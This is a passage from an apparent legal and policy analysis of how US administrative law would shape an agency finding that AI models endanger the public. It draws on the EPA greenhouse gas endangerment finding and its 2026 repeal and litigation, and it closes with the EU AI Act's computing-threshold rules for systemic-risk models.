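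The table leaves out the hardest question. Suppose the agency estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe per year, and nobody disputes the figure. Whether that chance "endangers" the public depends partly on what the word means and partly on a judgment about risk, and lawyers disagree about how much deference courts now give agencies on such mixed questions. The words "in the Administrator's judgment" help the agency. Congress could write the trade-off between severity and likelihood into the statute and also let the agency define "endanger", as it let the nuclear regulator define a safety hazard. A general power to write rules isn't enough for an agency to get deference, according to a speaker quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami*.

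### Predictions about things that haven't happened

The factual part of an AI finding would consist mostly of predictions, and the case law on predictions favours agencies. In *Baltimore Gas* (1983), the Supreme Court reviewed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption that permanently buried nuclear waste would release no significant radiation. Nobody could check this assumption because no permanent repository existed. The Court upheld it and said judges should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science.

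The Court went further in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah, after an environmental review of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court found that the review had not adequately examined the extra drilling and refining the line would encourage. All eight participating justices disagreed. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, distinguished the case from *Loper Bright*, explaining that judges interpret statutes for themselves but should defer to an agency's predictive or scientific judgments, including about which effects are significant.

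*Seven County* may help an AI agency less than it appears to. The environmental review law only requires agencies to study consequences, and deference in that case allowed a project to proceed. Judges may examine a prediction more closely when it keeps a company's product off the market, especially under the substantial-evidence test. In September 2026 the Fifth Circuit threw out the EPA's finding on methylene chloride partly because of how the agency handled the science.

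Courts limit even the judgments that Congress openly delegates to agencies. One Clean Air Act provision lets the EPA regulate toxic pollutants from power plants only after finding this "appropriate and necessary". The agency made the finding without considering the cost of regulation, which it estimated at $9.6 billion a year. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Court held, five to four, that the agency could not reasonably read "appropriate" as allowing it to ignore cost entirely. If an AI statute used "appropriate" or "reasonable" as its test, the agency would probably have to consider cost in its finding, whether or not the drafters intended that.

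### What the counts of wins and losses show

The best baseline for the *Chevron* years is *Chevron in the Circuit Courts*, which examined 1,558 agency interpretations that appeals courts reviewed from 2003 through 2013. The courts upheld 71 percent of them. They applied *Chevron* to 77 percent, and agencies won nearly 25 percentage points more often in those cases. That works out to a win rate of about 77 percent with deference and about 52 percent without it.

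In June 2026 the Center for Progressive Reform, which favours strong regulation, published *The Dawn of the Loper Bright Era*, by James Goodwin and Federico Holm. The report covers 91 federal decisions from roughly the first 14 months after the ruling. Courts accepted the agency's reading of its statute in 57 percent of them. That is close to the rate at which agencies won without deference before the ruling, as one would expect if courts no longer defer in any case. But with only 91 decisions, chance could move the figure by about ten points either way. A Justice Department lawyer quoted by Thomson Reuters described agency win rates since the ruling as "pretty consistent".

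Win rates are also a poor measure of the law's effect. Agencies that expect less deference may write more cautious rules, and companies may bring weaker cases than before. The administration has also changed, so agencies are defending different kinds of decisions. *Deference Realities* (2026), which draws on about 500,000 published cases, begins with an analysis of what win rates can and cannot show about deference.

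Goodwin and Holm found that agencies won most often when the court decided that Congress had given them discretion, and least often when it thought the statute was clear.

Both sides of the debate can use this result. Ryan Mulvey, who helped represent the herring companies, replied in the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) that judges are doing what the ruling requires. On this view, the change hurts only agencies that stretch vague statutes. An agency whose statute sets a clear test and leaves room for judgment has lost little, and Congress can write both into the law.

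Goodwin thinks that judges can now use their power to interpret statutes to advance their own policy preferences. This could also weaken agencies' findings. A company that can't win on the evidence has good reason to present its complaint as a question about what the statute means, since a judge will decide that question without deferring to the agency. This happened to OSHA even before *Chevron*, when a dispute over factory evidence on benzene was decided on the meaning of the word "safe".

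Mulvey's argument is stronger for a new statute, whose drafters know the new rules on deference, and Goodwin's is stronger for an old one that Congress hasn't updated. AI has no statute yet, so whoever drafts one can still avoid most of the damage from the ruling. But the drafters will not foresee every danger, and judges will decide whether the statute covers the ones they missed.

### When the danger is too big for the statute

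The major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress for its biggest decisions, grew out of *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000). The FDA had said for decades that it could not regulate cigarettes as people normally used them. In 1996 it reversed itself, reasoning that nicotine is a drug and cigarettes are devices for delivering it, and restricted sales and advertising aimed at young people.

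The Court rejected the FDA's tobacco rule by five votes to four. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor accepted that tobacco might be the greatest threat to public health in the country. But she reasoned that the FDA's statute allows only products that are safe for their intended use, so the agency would have had to ban cigarettes. Congress had passed six laws since 1965 that assumed cigarettes would stay on sale. She added that Congress would not have delegated so important a decision in "so cryptic a fashion". Congress gave the FDA explicit power over tobacco in 2009.

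The same thing happened to a formal finding of danger in January 2022. OSHA can issue an emergency rule if it finds that workers face a "grave danger" from a new hazard. It used this power to require about 84 million workers to be vaccinated against Covid-19 or tested weekly, and estimated the rule would save more than 6,500 lives in six months. Six justices blocked it. They reasoned that Covid was a general danger of daily life, since people also catch it at home and at sports events, and that Congress had not clearly authorized OSHA to regulate public health so broadly.

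Six months later, in *West Virginia v. EPA*, the Court named the doctrine in a majority opinion for the first time. The Clean Air Act tells the EPA to base limits for existing power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". The agency's 2015 plan treated a shift from coal to gas, wind and solar power as such a system. The agency expected coal's share of American electricity to fall from 38 percent in 2014 to 27 percent in 2030. The Court had suspended the plan in 2016, and as Boehme's *From Massachusetts to Major Questions* (2026) recounts, the Biden administration chose not to revive it. The justices still ruled that the EPA had exceeded its authority.

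The Supreme Court considered the major questions doctrine in a case about presidential emergency powers, *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026). The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President "regulate" imports after declaring an emergency over an unusual foreign threat. President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs. Six justices held that the Act does not authorize tariffs, and three of them relied on the doctrine, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). Justice Kagan and two others reached the same result without it. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes, as Reason (2026) reported, but that passage did not have a majority.

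The result matters for AI whichever reasoning one prefers. Declaring an emergency gave the President no remedies beyond those in the statute, however serious the emergency was.

These cases pose a problem for anyone who fears a catastrophe, because a grave danger tends to call for drastic measures, and drastic measures lead judges to demand explicit permission from Congress. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could require approval of AI models. That seems right, and the law should also name the strongest remedies it allows. If it mentioned only "safety standards", an agency that used it to halt a training run worth billions of dollars would probably lose in court.

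### How much Congress may hand over

A statute could in theory delegate too much power to an agency. The Court requires Congress to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, but it has not struck down a law for lacking one since 1935. Justice Rehnquist argued for reviving this limit in the benzene case, and several current justices are also interested in doing so.

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected the challengers' claim that Congress had handed over its power to tax to the Federal Communications Commission. The Commission decides how much phone companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and hospitals. Justice Kagan, writing for six justices, held that the law gave the Commission enough guidance because it may collect only an amount "sufficient" for programmes whose purposes Congress had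 described. Justices Gorsuch, Thomas and Alito dissented.

An AI law with a threshold finding should pass this test easily. In 2001 the Court unanimously accepted a Clean Air Act provision that tells the EPA to set air standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health", which is no more precise than a danger test for AI would be. The Court expects more guidance when the power is greater, so a law that let an agency license or ban any model without a finding would be more likely to fail. Requiring a finding therefore helps protect the agency's authority from legal challenge, as well as protecting the companies.

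### When an agency changes its mind

An agency that withdraws a finding has to justify the withdrawal. In 1977 the Transportation Department required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts, which it estimated could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. The Reagan administration repealed the rule in 1981, before it took effect. It said that carmakers planned to install detachable automatic belts and that many people would detach them.

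In *State Farm* (1983), the Court held that a repeal gets the same review as a new rule. The justices unanimously found the repeal in that case arbitrary because the agency had not considered requiring airbags, which would have avoided the problem it saw with detachable belts. Rehnquist wrote separately that a new administration may weigh costs and benefits differently from the last one, so long as it stays within the statute.

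*FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) clarified how the test applies when an agency changes its position. The Federal Communications Commission had long tolerated isolated swear words in live broadcasts, then decided to treat them as indecent. The Court accepted the change by five votes to four. Under the ruling, an agency must explain its new policy and show that it knows it is changing its position. It must give a more detailed explanation when the new policy rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings, or when people have come to rely heavily on the old policy.

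An administration could try to withdraw a finding that certain AI models are dangerous by arguing that they are safe, but it would then have to address the evidence behind the finding. It could avoid much of that work by arguing that the statute never covered such models. The EPA made this kind of legal argument when it withdrew its greenhouse gas finding in February 2026.

*Loper Bright* makes a repeal on legal grounds harder to undo once a court upholds it. Under *Chevron*, a court could uphold the repeal as one permissible reading of the statute, and the next administration could return to the other. But Bressman and Stack found that agencies rarely reversed themselves after the D.C. Circuit upheld their regulations under *Chevron*'s second step between 2004 and 2024, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *The Myth of Regulatory Whiplash*. Under *Loper Bright*, a court that agrees with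 the legal argument settles what the statute means, and only Congress or a later court can restore the finding.

### Who can fire the people who make the finding

Congress has often tried to protect technical decisions from politics by giving them to commissions whose members the President could remove only for misconduct or neglect. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor*. In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued.

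In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided 6–3 on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who exercises it for him. The FTC exercises that power by writing binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing them. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the ruling upset more than a century of law and practice. The majority set the Federal Reserve apart because of its distinct history, and on the same day a 5–4 ruling let Fed governor Lisa Cook stay in her job while her case continues (Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026)).

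An AI commission modelled on the FTC would therefore have little independence. If its members were about to find a model dangerous, or refused to withdraw such a finding, the President could replace them. But the Court said that Congress may create independent bodies to assist with Congress's own work, and it contrasted the FTC's powers with purely investigative and informative ones. An independent panel could probably test AI models and publish the results, but it probably could not make a finding that by itself required a company to withhold a model, because that would be enforcing the law against a private party.

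A statute could require the Administrator to answer the panel's report by a deadline and explain any disagreement. The panel's evidence would then be in the record, and a court could ask whether the Administrator had addressed it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists other tools available to Congress. It can require a commission to have a minimum number of members before it acts, or to decide by a supermajority that needs support from the minority party. Both would make a finding harder to reverse but also harder to reach, which is a serious drawback if a dangerous model is weeks from release.

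The ruling may affect agency staff as well as commissioners. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that its language is unusually broad and makes no exception for civil service protections. The scientists who test models and write up the evidence may have less job security than they thought, though other precedents protect them.

If the President fires the commissioners who made a finding, it still stands unless their replacements repeal it and give reasons that satisfy *State Farm*. But if he replaces the commissioners before they vote, there may be no finding, and a court can do little if the commission never makes one, unless the statute sets a deadline.

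## The greenhouse gas finding: made in 2009, upheld in 2012, repealed in 2026

The first Trump administration weakened some of the rules that depended on the EPA's finding that greenhouse gases from new vehicles endanger the public, but it left the finding in place. The second Trump administration repealed it. The EPA made the finding ten years after the first petition and repealed it less than thirteen months after an executive order.

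### The refusal of 2003 and Massachusetts v. EPA

In 1999 environmental groups petitioned the EPA to limit greenhouse gases from new vehicles, as Mondaq's *The Future of Climate Change Regulation and Litigation* recounts. The agency refused in 2003. It argued that the Clean Air Act dealt with local pollution, so climate change was not "air pollution" and the gases causing it were not "air pollutants". It also argued, citing the Supreme Court's tobacco ruling, that Congress would not have given it such a large decision without saying so clearly. Even if it had the power, it said, using it would be unwise, because the science was still developing and the government preferred other ways of cutting emissions.

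Massachusetts and other states sued, and in April 2007 the Supreme Court ruled for them five to four. The first dispute was over standing to sue. The EPA said American vehicles were too small a part of a worldwide problem for a court order to help Massachusetts, which was losing coastline to the rising sea. Justice Stevens, who also wrote the main opinion in the benzene case, replied that agencies usually deal with massive problems piece by piece. By any standard, he wrote, American vehicles make a "meaningful contribution" to greenhouse gas concentrations.

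The Court held that the Act's definition of "air pollutant" plainly covers greenhouse gases. It said the tobacco ruling didn't help the EPA, because limiting car emissions was very different from banning cigarettes and Congress had passed no law that conflicted with such limits. Stevens thought Congress had used broad words on purpose, so that new science would not make the Act obsolete.

The Court also rejected the EPA's policy reasons as "divorced from the statutory text". Under the Act, the agency's only question was whether these emissions contribute to pollution that may reasonably be anticipated to endanger people. It could find that they do and regulate, or find that they do not. It could also explain why it was unable to decide, for instance because the science was too uncertain, but it could not refuse to decide because it disliked the consequences.

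The ruling set no deadline. In a July 2008 notice, the EPA asked for comments and warned that regulation under the Act could "touch every household in the land". It made no decision before President Bush left office. The EPA made the finding under President Obama, 32 months after the ruling.

### Two findings and a share of 4.3 percent

In December 2009 the EPA published two findings, one for each part of the statute's test. In the endangerment finding, the agency concluded that the worldwide atmospheric concentration of six gases, including carbon dioxide and methane, endangers both health and welfare. In the "cause or contribute" finding, it concluded that new American vehicles emit four of the six gases and so add to that concentration.

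The agency did little new research for the first finding. It relied on assessments by bodies such as the UN's climate panel and the US Global Change Research Program, which summarize thousands of studies. It expected the gases to harm health indirectly, because higher temperatures, worse air quality and more extreme weather would raise the risk of illness and death. Harm to welfare included damage to coasts, farms, forests, water supplies and wildlife. The EPA did not name a temperature or a concentration at which danger begins. OSHA had lost its rule on 428 substances for lack of that kind of estimate, but it had to show a significant risk for each substance.

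For its second finding, the EPA used 2005 data, in which the kinds of vehicles it could regulate produced 4.3 percent of the world's annual greenhouse gas emissions. The agency admitted that it would usually want a larger share for an ordinary local pollutant. But it reasoned that no single source dominates climate change, and a rule that excused small contributors would excuse nearly everybody, so each had to "do their part". This reasoning makes sense, but it meant the EPA used a lower bar for climate change than for other problems, and critics returned to the agency's admission in 2026.

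The findings contained no limits on anything. The first emission standards followed in 2010 and applied to cars from model year 2012.

### Upheld in 2012, confined in 2014

Industry groups and several states challenged the finding in the D.C. Circuit. They argued that the EPA had handed its judgment to outside panels, that the science was too uncertain, and that the agency should have set a numerical danger level and considered people's ability to adapt. In *Coalition for Responsible Regulation v. EPA* (2012), three judges unanimously rejected these arguments.

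The judges allowed the EPA to rely on summaries of other people's research, writing that it need not "re-prove the existence of the atom" whenever it faces a scientific question. They also rejected the demand for a numerical threshold. Citing the *Ethyl* decision on leaded gasoline, they treated danger as a combination of probability and severity. They held that the agency had to decide only whether the pollution may reasonably be anticipated to endanger people and whether vehicles contribute to it.

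The judges applied the lenient arbitrary-and-capricious test. The challengers also objected that the agency had not submitted the finding to its Science Advisory Board, but the court said they had not shown that review by the board would have changed the result.

The 2012 ruling suggests that an agency considering an AI finding could rely on published evaluations by outside laboratories and on expert reviews, without repeating each test. But climate scientists had been measuring the atmosphere for decades, and their main assessments agreed. Evidence about AI is newer and more contested, and a court would be harder to satisfy if the reviews disagreed.

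The Supreme Court declined to hear the challenge to the finding itself, but it agreed to consider a question about the finding's other effects. The EPA believed that once it had limited greenhouse gases from cars, the Act automatically required permits for factories and other buildings that emitted large amounts of the same gases. Congress had defined "large" as 100 or 250 tons a year, which is a lot for soot but very little for carbon dioxide. Taken literally, the law would have raised construction permit applications from about 800 a year to nearly 82,000 and required operating permits for about 6.1 million sites. The EPA tried to avoid this by raising the threshold to as much as 100,000 tons.

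In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), five justices held that an agency may not rewrite numbers that Congress put in a statute, and that greenhouse gas emissions alone could not make a plant need a Clean Air Act permit. But the Court also ruled, seven to two, that the EPA could limit greenhouse gases at plants that already needed a permit for other pollutants. This left the EPA able to regulate the sources of 83 percent of greenhouse gases from stationary sites, only slightly less than the 86 percent it had wanted.

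One finding can trigger duties that nobody planned. Congress wrote the 100-ton limit for other pollutants, but a finding about cars extended it to carbon dioxide. An AI statute should list the duties that follow from a finding, so that a finding about one kind of danger doesn't trigger duties meant for another.

The EPA went on to rely on the finding for power plant rules in 2015 and for limits on methane from oil and gas sites in 2016. In 2010 and again in 2022, it rejected petitions to reconsider the finding.

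### A repeal without a new scientific finding

On his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered the EPA to report on whether the finding was lawful. A month later the EPA's Administrator, Lee Zeldin, recommended that the agency reconsider it, and on 1 August the agency published a proposal to repeal it. More than 600 people spoke at four days of hearings, and the agency received about 572,000 written comments. It published the final rule, *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), on 18 February, and the repeal took effect on 20 April.

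In its proposal, the EPA argued that the law had never allowed the finding and, as a fallback, that the science did not support it. For the scientific argument, it relied heavily on a report by the Climate Working Group, five outside scientists whom the Department of Energy had chosen to criticize mainstream climate research.

A group of 85 climate scientists published a rebuttal of the scientific argument, and the National Academies of Sciences submitted a report on the evidence that greenhouse gases harm Americans. According to *Eliminating the Foundation*, a Harvard Law School analysis by Kranz, Jenks and Dewey (2026), both concluded that the case for the 2009 finding had become stronger. Two environmental groups sued, and in January 2026 a federal judge declared that the working group had broken the law on advisory committees, which requires open meetings, open records and a fair balance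 of views.

In the final rule, the EPA dropped the fallback and said it was not relying on the working group's reports. It wrote that Zeldin "continues to harbor concerns" about the science but that the agency had no authority to settle the matter. The EPA therefore repealed the finding without formally finding that greenhouse gases are harmless, which no other federal agency has done either.

The EPA based the repeal on the meaning of the statute, so it did not have to respond point by point to the scientific evidence gathered since 2009. But it also gave up the deference that judges still show to an agency's scientific judgment.

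A repeal on legal grounds is also harder for a later administration to undo once the courts uphold it. Kranz and colleagues think the EPA chose a legal argument partly for that reason. The choice also fits the agency's insistence that the statute has a single best meaning.

Some critics of the repeal are usually sceptical of regulation. An article in a magazine of the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research group, called the EPA's legal arguments strained and internally inconsistent, and criticised the agency for using them instead of better science.

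### The arguments for repeal, and the replies

The EPA's first argument is that "air pollution" in the section on vehicles means pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, as smog does. This reading would exclude gases that mix through the whole atmosphere and cause harm by warming the planet. The agency says this was the usual understanding before 2009, and that without some limit even water vapour would qualify as a pollutant.

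The words "local or regional" do not appear in the section. The Act's definition of "welfare" includes effects on climate, though the EPA now says this means only local weather patterns. The larger obstacle to the EPA's reading is *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), which the agency says decided only the meaning of "air pollutant", not of "air pollution". But the Court ordered the agency to decide "whether greenhouse gases cause or contribute to climate change", which makes little sense if climate change can't be air pollution. A lower court would find it hard to accept the EPA's reading without contradicting the 2007 decision.

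The Supreme Court could narrow or overrule its 2007 decision on vehicles. None of the five justices in the majority is still on the Court, and Chief Justice Roberts wrote one of the dissents. In the 2026 case on tariffs, Justice Gorsuch, writing only for himself, described the 2014 permit ruling as holding that "air pollutant" does not include greenhouse gases. Kranz and colleagues object that this overstates the ruling, which left the 2007 decision in place.

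The second argument is that new American vehicles contribute too little. In 2009 the EPA asked whether the world's greenhouse gases together endanger people, and then whether vehicles add to them. It now says it should have asked whether emissions from new vehicles alone cause enough harm, through a chain of events that is not too long or uncertain.

Ethyl Corporation made much the same argument about lead, and Congress responded in 1977 by adding the word "contribute" to the law. The EPA's new reading leaves that word with little effect. If each country could divide its emissions into cars, ships, power plants and so on, no category would ever look dangerous. Still, "contribute" must have some lower limit, or a single lawnmower would count, and the EPA set no clear limit in 2009. This argument seems stronger than the first.

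The EPA's third argument is that it may not publish a finding first and set standards later. It says it must do both together, so that it considers what regulation would cost and achieve before committing to it. It cites *Michigan v. EPA*, the power plant case in which the Court held that an agency could not ignore cost.

But in that case the statutory test was whether regulation was "appropriate and necessary". The vehicle section has no such wording and makes cost relevant only after the finding. The Supreme Court in 2007 and the D.C. Circuit in 2012 both treated the finding as a separate, scientific step. The EPA also wrote in the final rule that cost played no part in its legal reasons, except where it expressly said otherwise. Its main objection to the 2009 finding is therefore that the agency took the steps in the wrong order.

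With AI too, an agency that has to design a complete rule before it can declare a danger will take longer to declare one, and the design will give opponents more to attack.

Fourth, the EPA invokes the major questions doctrine. It argues that how the country responds to climate change is a huge economic and political decision, and that Congress never clearly gave the agency the power to make it. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the EPA estimates that repeal will save more than $1.3 trillion in vehicle costs.

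The challengers can answer that the Court rejected an early form of this argument in 2007 and called the vehicle standards a "modest step" in 2014. In *West Virginia v. EPA*, the justices objected to how the agency regulated power plants but did not question whether it could regulate their greenhouse gases at all. Congress has also passed laws on the assumption that the EPA has this power. A 2022 law put a charge on excess methane from oil and gas sites and relied on the EPA's methane rules. In 2025, Congress delayed the charge by ten years but did not abolish it.

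Kranz and colleagues add that a finding is only a scientific judgment and requires no particular standard. That reply is weaker than the others, because a finding under this section obliges the EPA to set some standard. But if the most recent standards go too far, for example by pushing carmakers towards electric vehicles, a court could strike them down and leave the finding in place.

The last argument is futility. The EPA modelled what would happen if American vehicles emitted less:

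| Scenario | Warming avoided by 2050 | Warming avoided by 2100 | Sea-level rise avoided by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No greenhouse gases from any US vehicle, new or old | 0.013 °C | 0.037 °C | 1.40 cm |
| Half that effect, roughly what the 2024 standards required | 0.007 °C | 0.019 °C | 0.7 cm |

Measured global temperature varied by 0.14 °C between 2016 and 2025, nearly four times the largest temperature figure in the table. The EPA concluded that the standards could not make a material difference and that it was unreasonable to impose enormous costs for so little effect.

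The comparison with recent variation is a poor test. It shows that nobody could detect the standards' effect in a given year's temperatures, but a small permanent rise still adds to every hot year that follows. The agency used to reason that each ton of carbon dioxide it prevented would bring benefits for centuries. In 2007 the Supreme Court rejected the idea that small steps are worthless, though it did so while deciding who could sue.

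The futility argument also depends on climate models, so the repeal doesn't rest purely on legal grounds. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Trump EPA’s Endangerment Finding Repeal* goes further and argues that the agency is still attacking the science under the label of statutory interpretation, which spares it from having to produce evidence. That seems a fair description of the claim that the causal chain is too uncertain. It fits the "local or regional" argument less well, since someone could accept all of climate science and still read the statute that way.

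An AI company could use the second and fifth arguments almost unchanged. It could argue that when foreign laboratories offer models with similar abilities, one American model adds little to the danger and restricting it achieves little. This will sometimes be true, and a regulator should consider it when choosing a remedy. But if it counted at the finding stage, no model could be found dangerous while a comparable one existed elsewhere. Congress could prevent this by stating that a model can contribute to a danger even when others contribute too.

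The EPA describes its grounds as independent, so that the repeal survives if a court accepts any one of them. How permanent it is would depend on which one:

| If courts accept only this argument | What a later EPA could still do about greenhouse gases from vehicles |
|---|---|
| Pollution must be local or regional | Nothing without a new law |
| New US vehicles contribute too little | Make a new finding if it could show enough harm from those vehicles alone |
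| The finding and the standards must come together | Make the finding again in the same rule as the standards |
| Major questions | Nothing until Congress clearly permits it |
| Futility | Redo the analysis and set new standards |

### The lawsuits

Challenges to the repeal go to the D.C. Circuit. Public health groups and eighteen young people filed on the day of publication, and an electric vehicle association filed two days later. On 19 March, 24 states and about a dozen cities and counties joined them in a case again called *Massachusetts v. EPA*, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's timeline.

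Much of the dispute so far has been about the futility analysis. In April the states and environmental groups asked the EPA to reconsider the repeal, arguing that its technical analysis appeared only after public comment had closed. The agency responds that it had asked for comments on futility, received modelling from commenters and checked it. The complaint has some force, because a similar late change counted against the EPA's first asbestos ban in 1991.

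In April, environmental groups also asked the court to wait 90 days before calling for proposed briefing schedules, E&E News reported in *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*. On 22 April the court set deadlines only for preliminary motions and said it would turn to the main briefs after resolving them. One of those motions, filed in May, asked the judges to suspend the repeal while the case continued. In June, Chemnick (2026) reported in *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process* that environmental and public health groups had sued the EPA over its procedure. On 29 July, about 20 states, several large cities and major environmental groups asked the court to pause the case for 30 days so that the EPA could redo the futility analysis.

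By mid-August, six months after the first lawsuit, the court had not ruled on the outstanding motions or set a schedule for the main briefs, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog that supports the repeal.

Supporters of the repeal suspect that the delay is deliberate. Menton (2026), in *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*, suggests that the court may be leaving time for a new administration to reverse the policy in 2029. A slow case does help the challengers in that respect, but they also have a legal reason for their requests. The Clean Air Act lets a court consider only objections that someone raised during the comment period, so a challenger whose objection arose later has to take it to the EPA first. Delay also hurts the challengers, because the repeal stays in force in the meantime.

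The lawyer Jeff Holmstead said on a podcast that a favourable ruling from three D.C. Circuit judges could be "the worst possible outcome" for the administration, because officials want the case to reach the Supreme Court (quoted in Bracewell, 2026). The justices would have less reason to take the case if the lower court had upheld the repeal, and if they declined it, *Massachusetts v. EPA* would remain a precedent that a later administration could use.

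### What fell, and what the states may now do

The repeal ended every federal greenhouse gas standard for cars, trucks and their engines. Manufacturers no longer have to measure, control or report these emissions, even for vehicles they have already built. Other limits, including those on pollutants such as nitrogen oxides, remain in force, as do the separate fuel economy standards, according to Foley & Lardner's *Trump Administration Repeals Endangerment Finding*.

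The repeal also left the federal greenhouse gas rules for factories, power plants and oil and gas sites formally in place. Davis Polk notes that much of the reasoning could apply to those rules too, since they use the same term, "air pollution". The EPA had already proposed in June 2025 to drop its limits for power plants, arguing that these plants do not contribute significantly to dangerous pollution. In September 2026 Earthjustice, one of the groups suing, wrote that the agency was now doing to power plants what it had done to vehicles (*Trump’s EPA Rolled Back the ‘Endangerment Finding.’ We’re Taking Them to Court*, 2026).

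Many companies did not want the repeal. Industry largely did not ask the EPA for it, and many commenters worried about lawsuits and a patchwork of state rules. Federal regulation had been protecting companies from both.

The protection rests partly on a 2011 Supreme Court decision, *American Electric Power v. Connecticut*. Several states had sued power companies to force them to cut emissions, relying on federal common law, which is law made by federal judges. The Court threw out the claims because Congress had already given the job of regulating those emissions to the EPA. If the EPA has no such job, that reason no longer applies, and judges may have to reconsider whether such claims are possible.

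Suits under state law raise a similar issue. Several state and local governments are suing oil companies for the costs of climate damage. New York and Vermont have passed "climate superfund" laws that would charge fossil fuel companies for the cost of adapting to climate change. The federal government has sued both states, arguing, among other things, that the Clean Air Act blocks state action against emissions from elsewhere. But it has also announced that the Act gives it no power over greenhouse gases from cars, so it must explain how the same Act can stop states from dealing with them.

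The EPA sees no contradiction. Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Strikes at the Roots of Federal GHG Regulations* reports the agency's position that the Act still bars states from setting their own greenhouse gas rules for vehicles. This is plausible, because a separate section of the Act prohibits state emission standards for new vehicles whether or not the EPA has set any. In 2025 Congress also blocked California's attempts to regulate vehicle emissions more strictly than the EPA. No comparable section clearly covers lawsuits over damage from oil and gas, so the government's position on those lawsuits is harder to defend.

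The Supreme Court may answer part of this before it reaches the repeal. In February 2026, five days after the repeal appeared in the Federal Register, it agreed to hear *Suncor Energy v. Boulder County*, in which oil companies want the justices to block a Colorado county's claims for climate damage. The federal government supports the companies. The Court has also asked whether it has jurisdiction, so it may not decide the main question. If the county wins, oil companies could face damages claims under the laws of many different states, a risk that having a single federal regulator had helped to prevent.

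## The European Union's AI Act: a danger threshold counted in computing power

The Clean Air Act leaves the finding of danger to the EPA, but the European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, writes part of the finding into the law as a number. A company that uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a general-purpose model must treat the model as having "systemic risk" unless it persuades the European Commission, the EU's executive, that the model is an exception. The Commission must make its own case only to add a smaller model to the class or take a model off the market.

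### How a model enters the class

The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* classifies a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language. Some of these models carry systemic risk, which the Act defines as a risk specific to the most capable models that significantly affects the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

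That definition resembles the Clean Air Act's "may reasonably be anticipated", but the test for entering the class doesn't mention harm. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs in the class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them. The class can therefore change as the most advanced models improve. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, adds that it may also change as society adapts to stronger models.

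Suppose a company plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It books the computers long in advance, and according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Act's preamble expects companies to know beforehand that they will cross the threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning this. With the notice, it may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that this argument must rest on what the model can do. If the Commission is not persuaded, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer and doesn't suspend the company's duties in the meantime. If the company doesn't report the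 model and the Commission finds out, the Commission can still designate it as posing systemic risk.

The Commission can also designate a model below the line, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. The panel can send an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission then weighs the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

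- the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and the computation used
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use
- its reach, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 business users in the EU have registered, and its number of end users

In guidance on AI agents, the European Commission has said that autonomy or tool use can be decisive here.

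| | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Below 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| How a model enters the class | Automatically | By a Commission decision |
| Who has to make the case | The company, to get out | The Commission, to bring it in |
| Main evidence | Computation, then the model's capabilities | The Annex XIII criteria |
| Later reassessment | Article 52 provides none | On request after six months, for new reasons |

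The right to reassessment covers only models that the Commission has designated. A company whose request fails can try again six months later. A company whose model crosses the computing threshold has only one explicit chance to contest its classification, when it notifies the Commission, even if the model is far behind the leaders two years later.

### What it takes to restrict a model

A company can release a model in this class without permission. It must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model against theft and tampering. As with American fuel additives, the company pays for the tests and can keep selling the product during testing.

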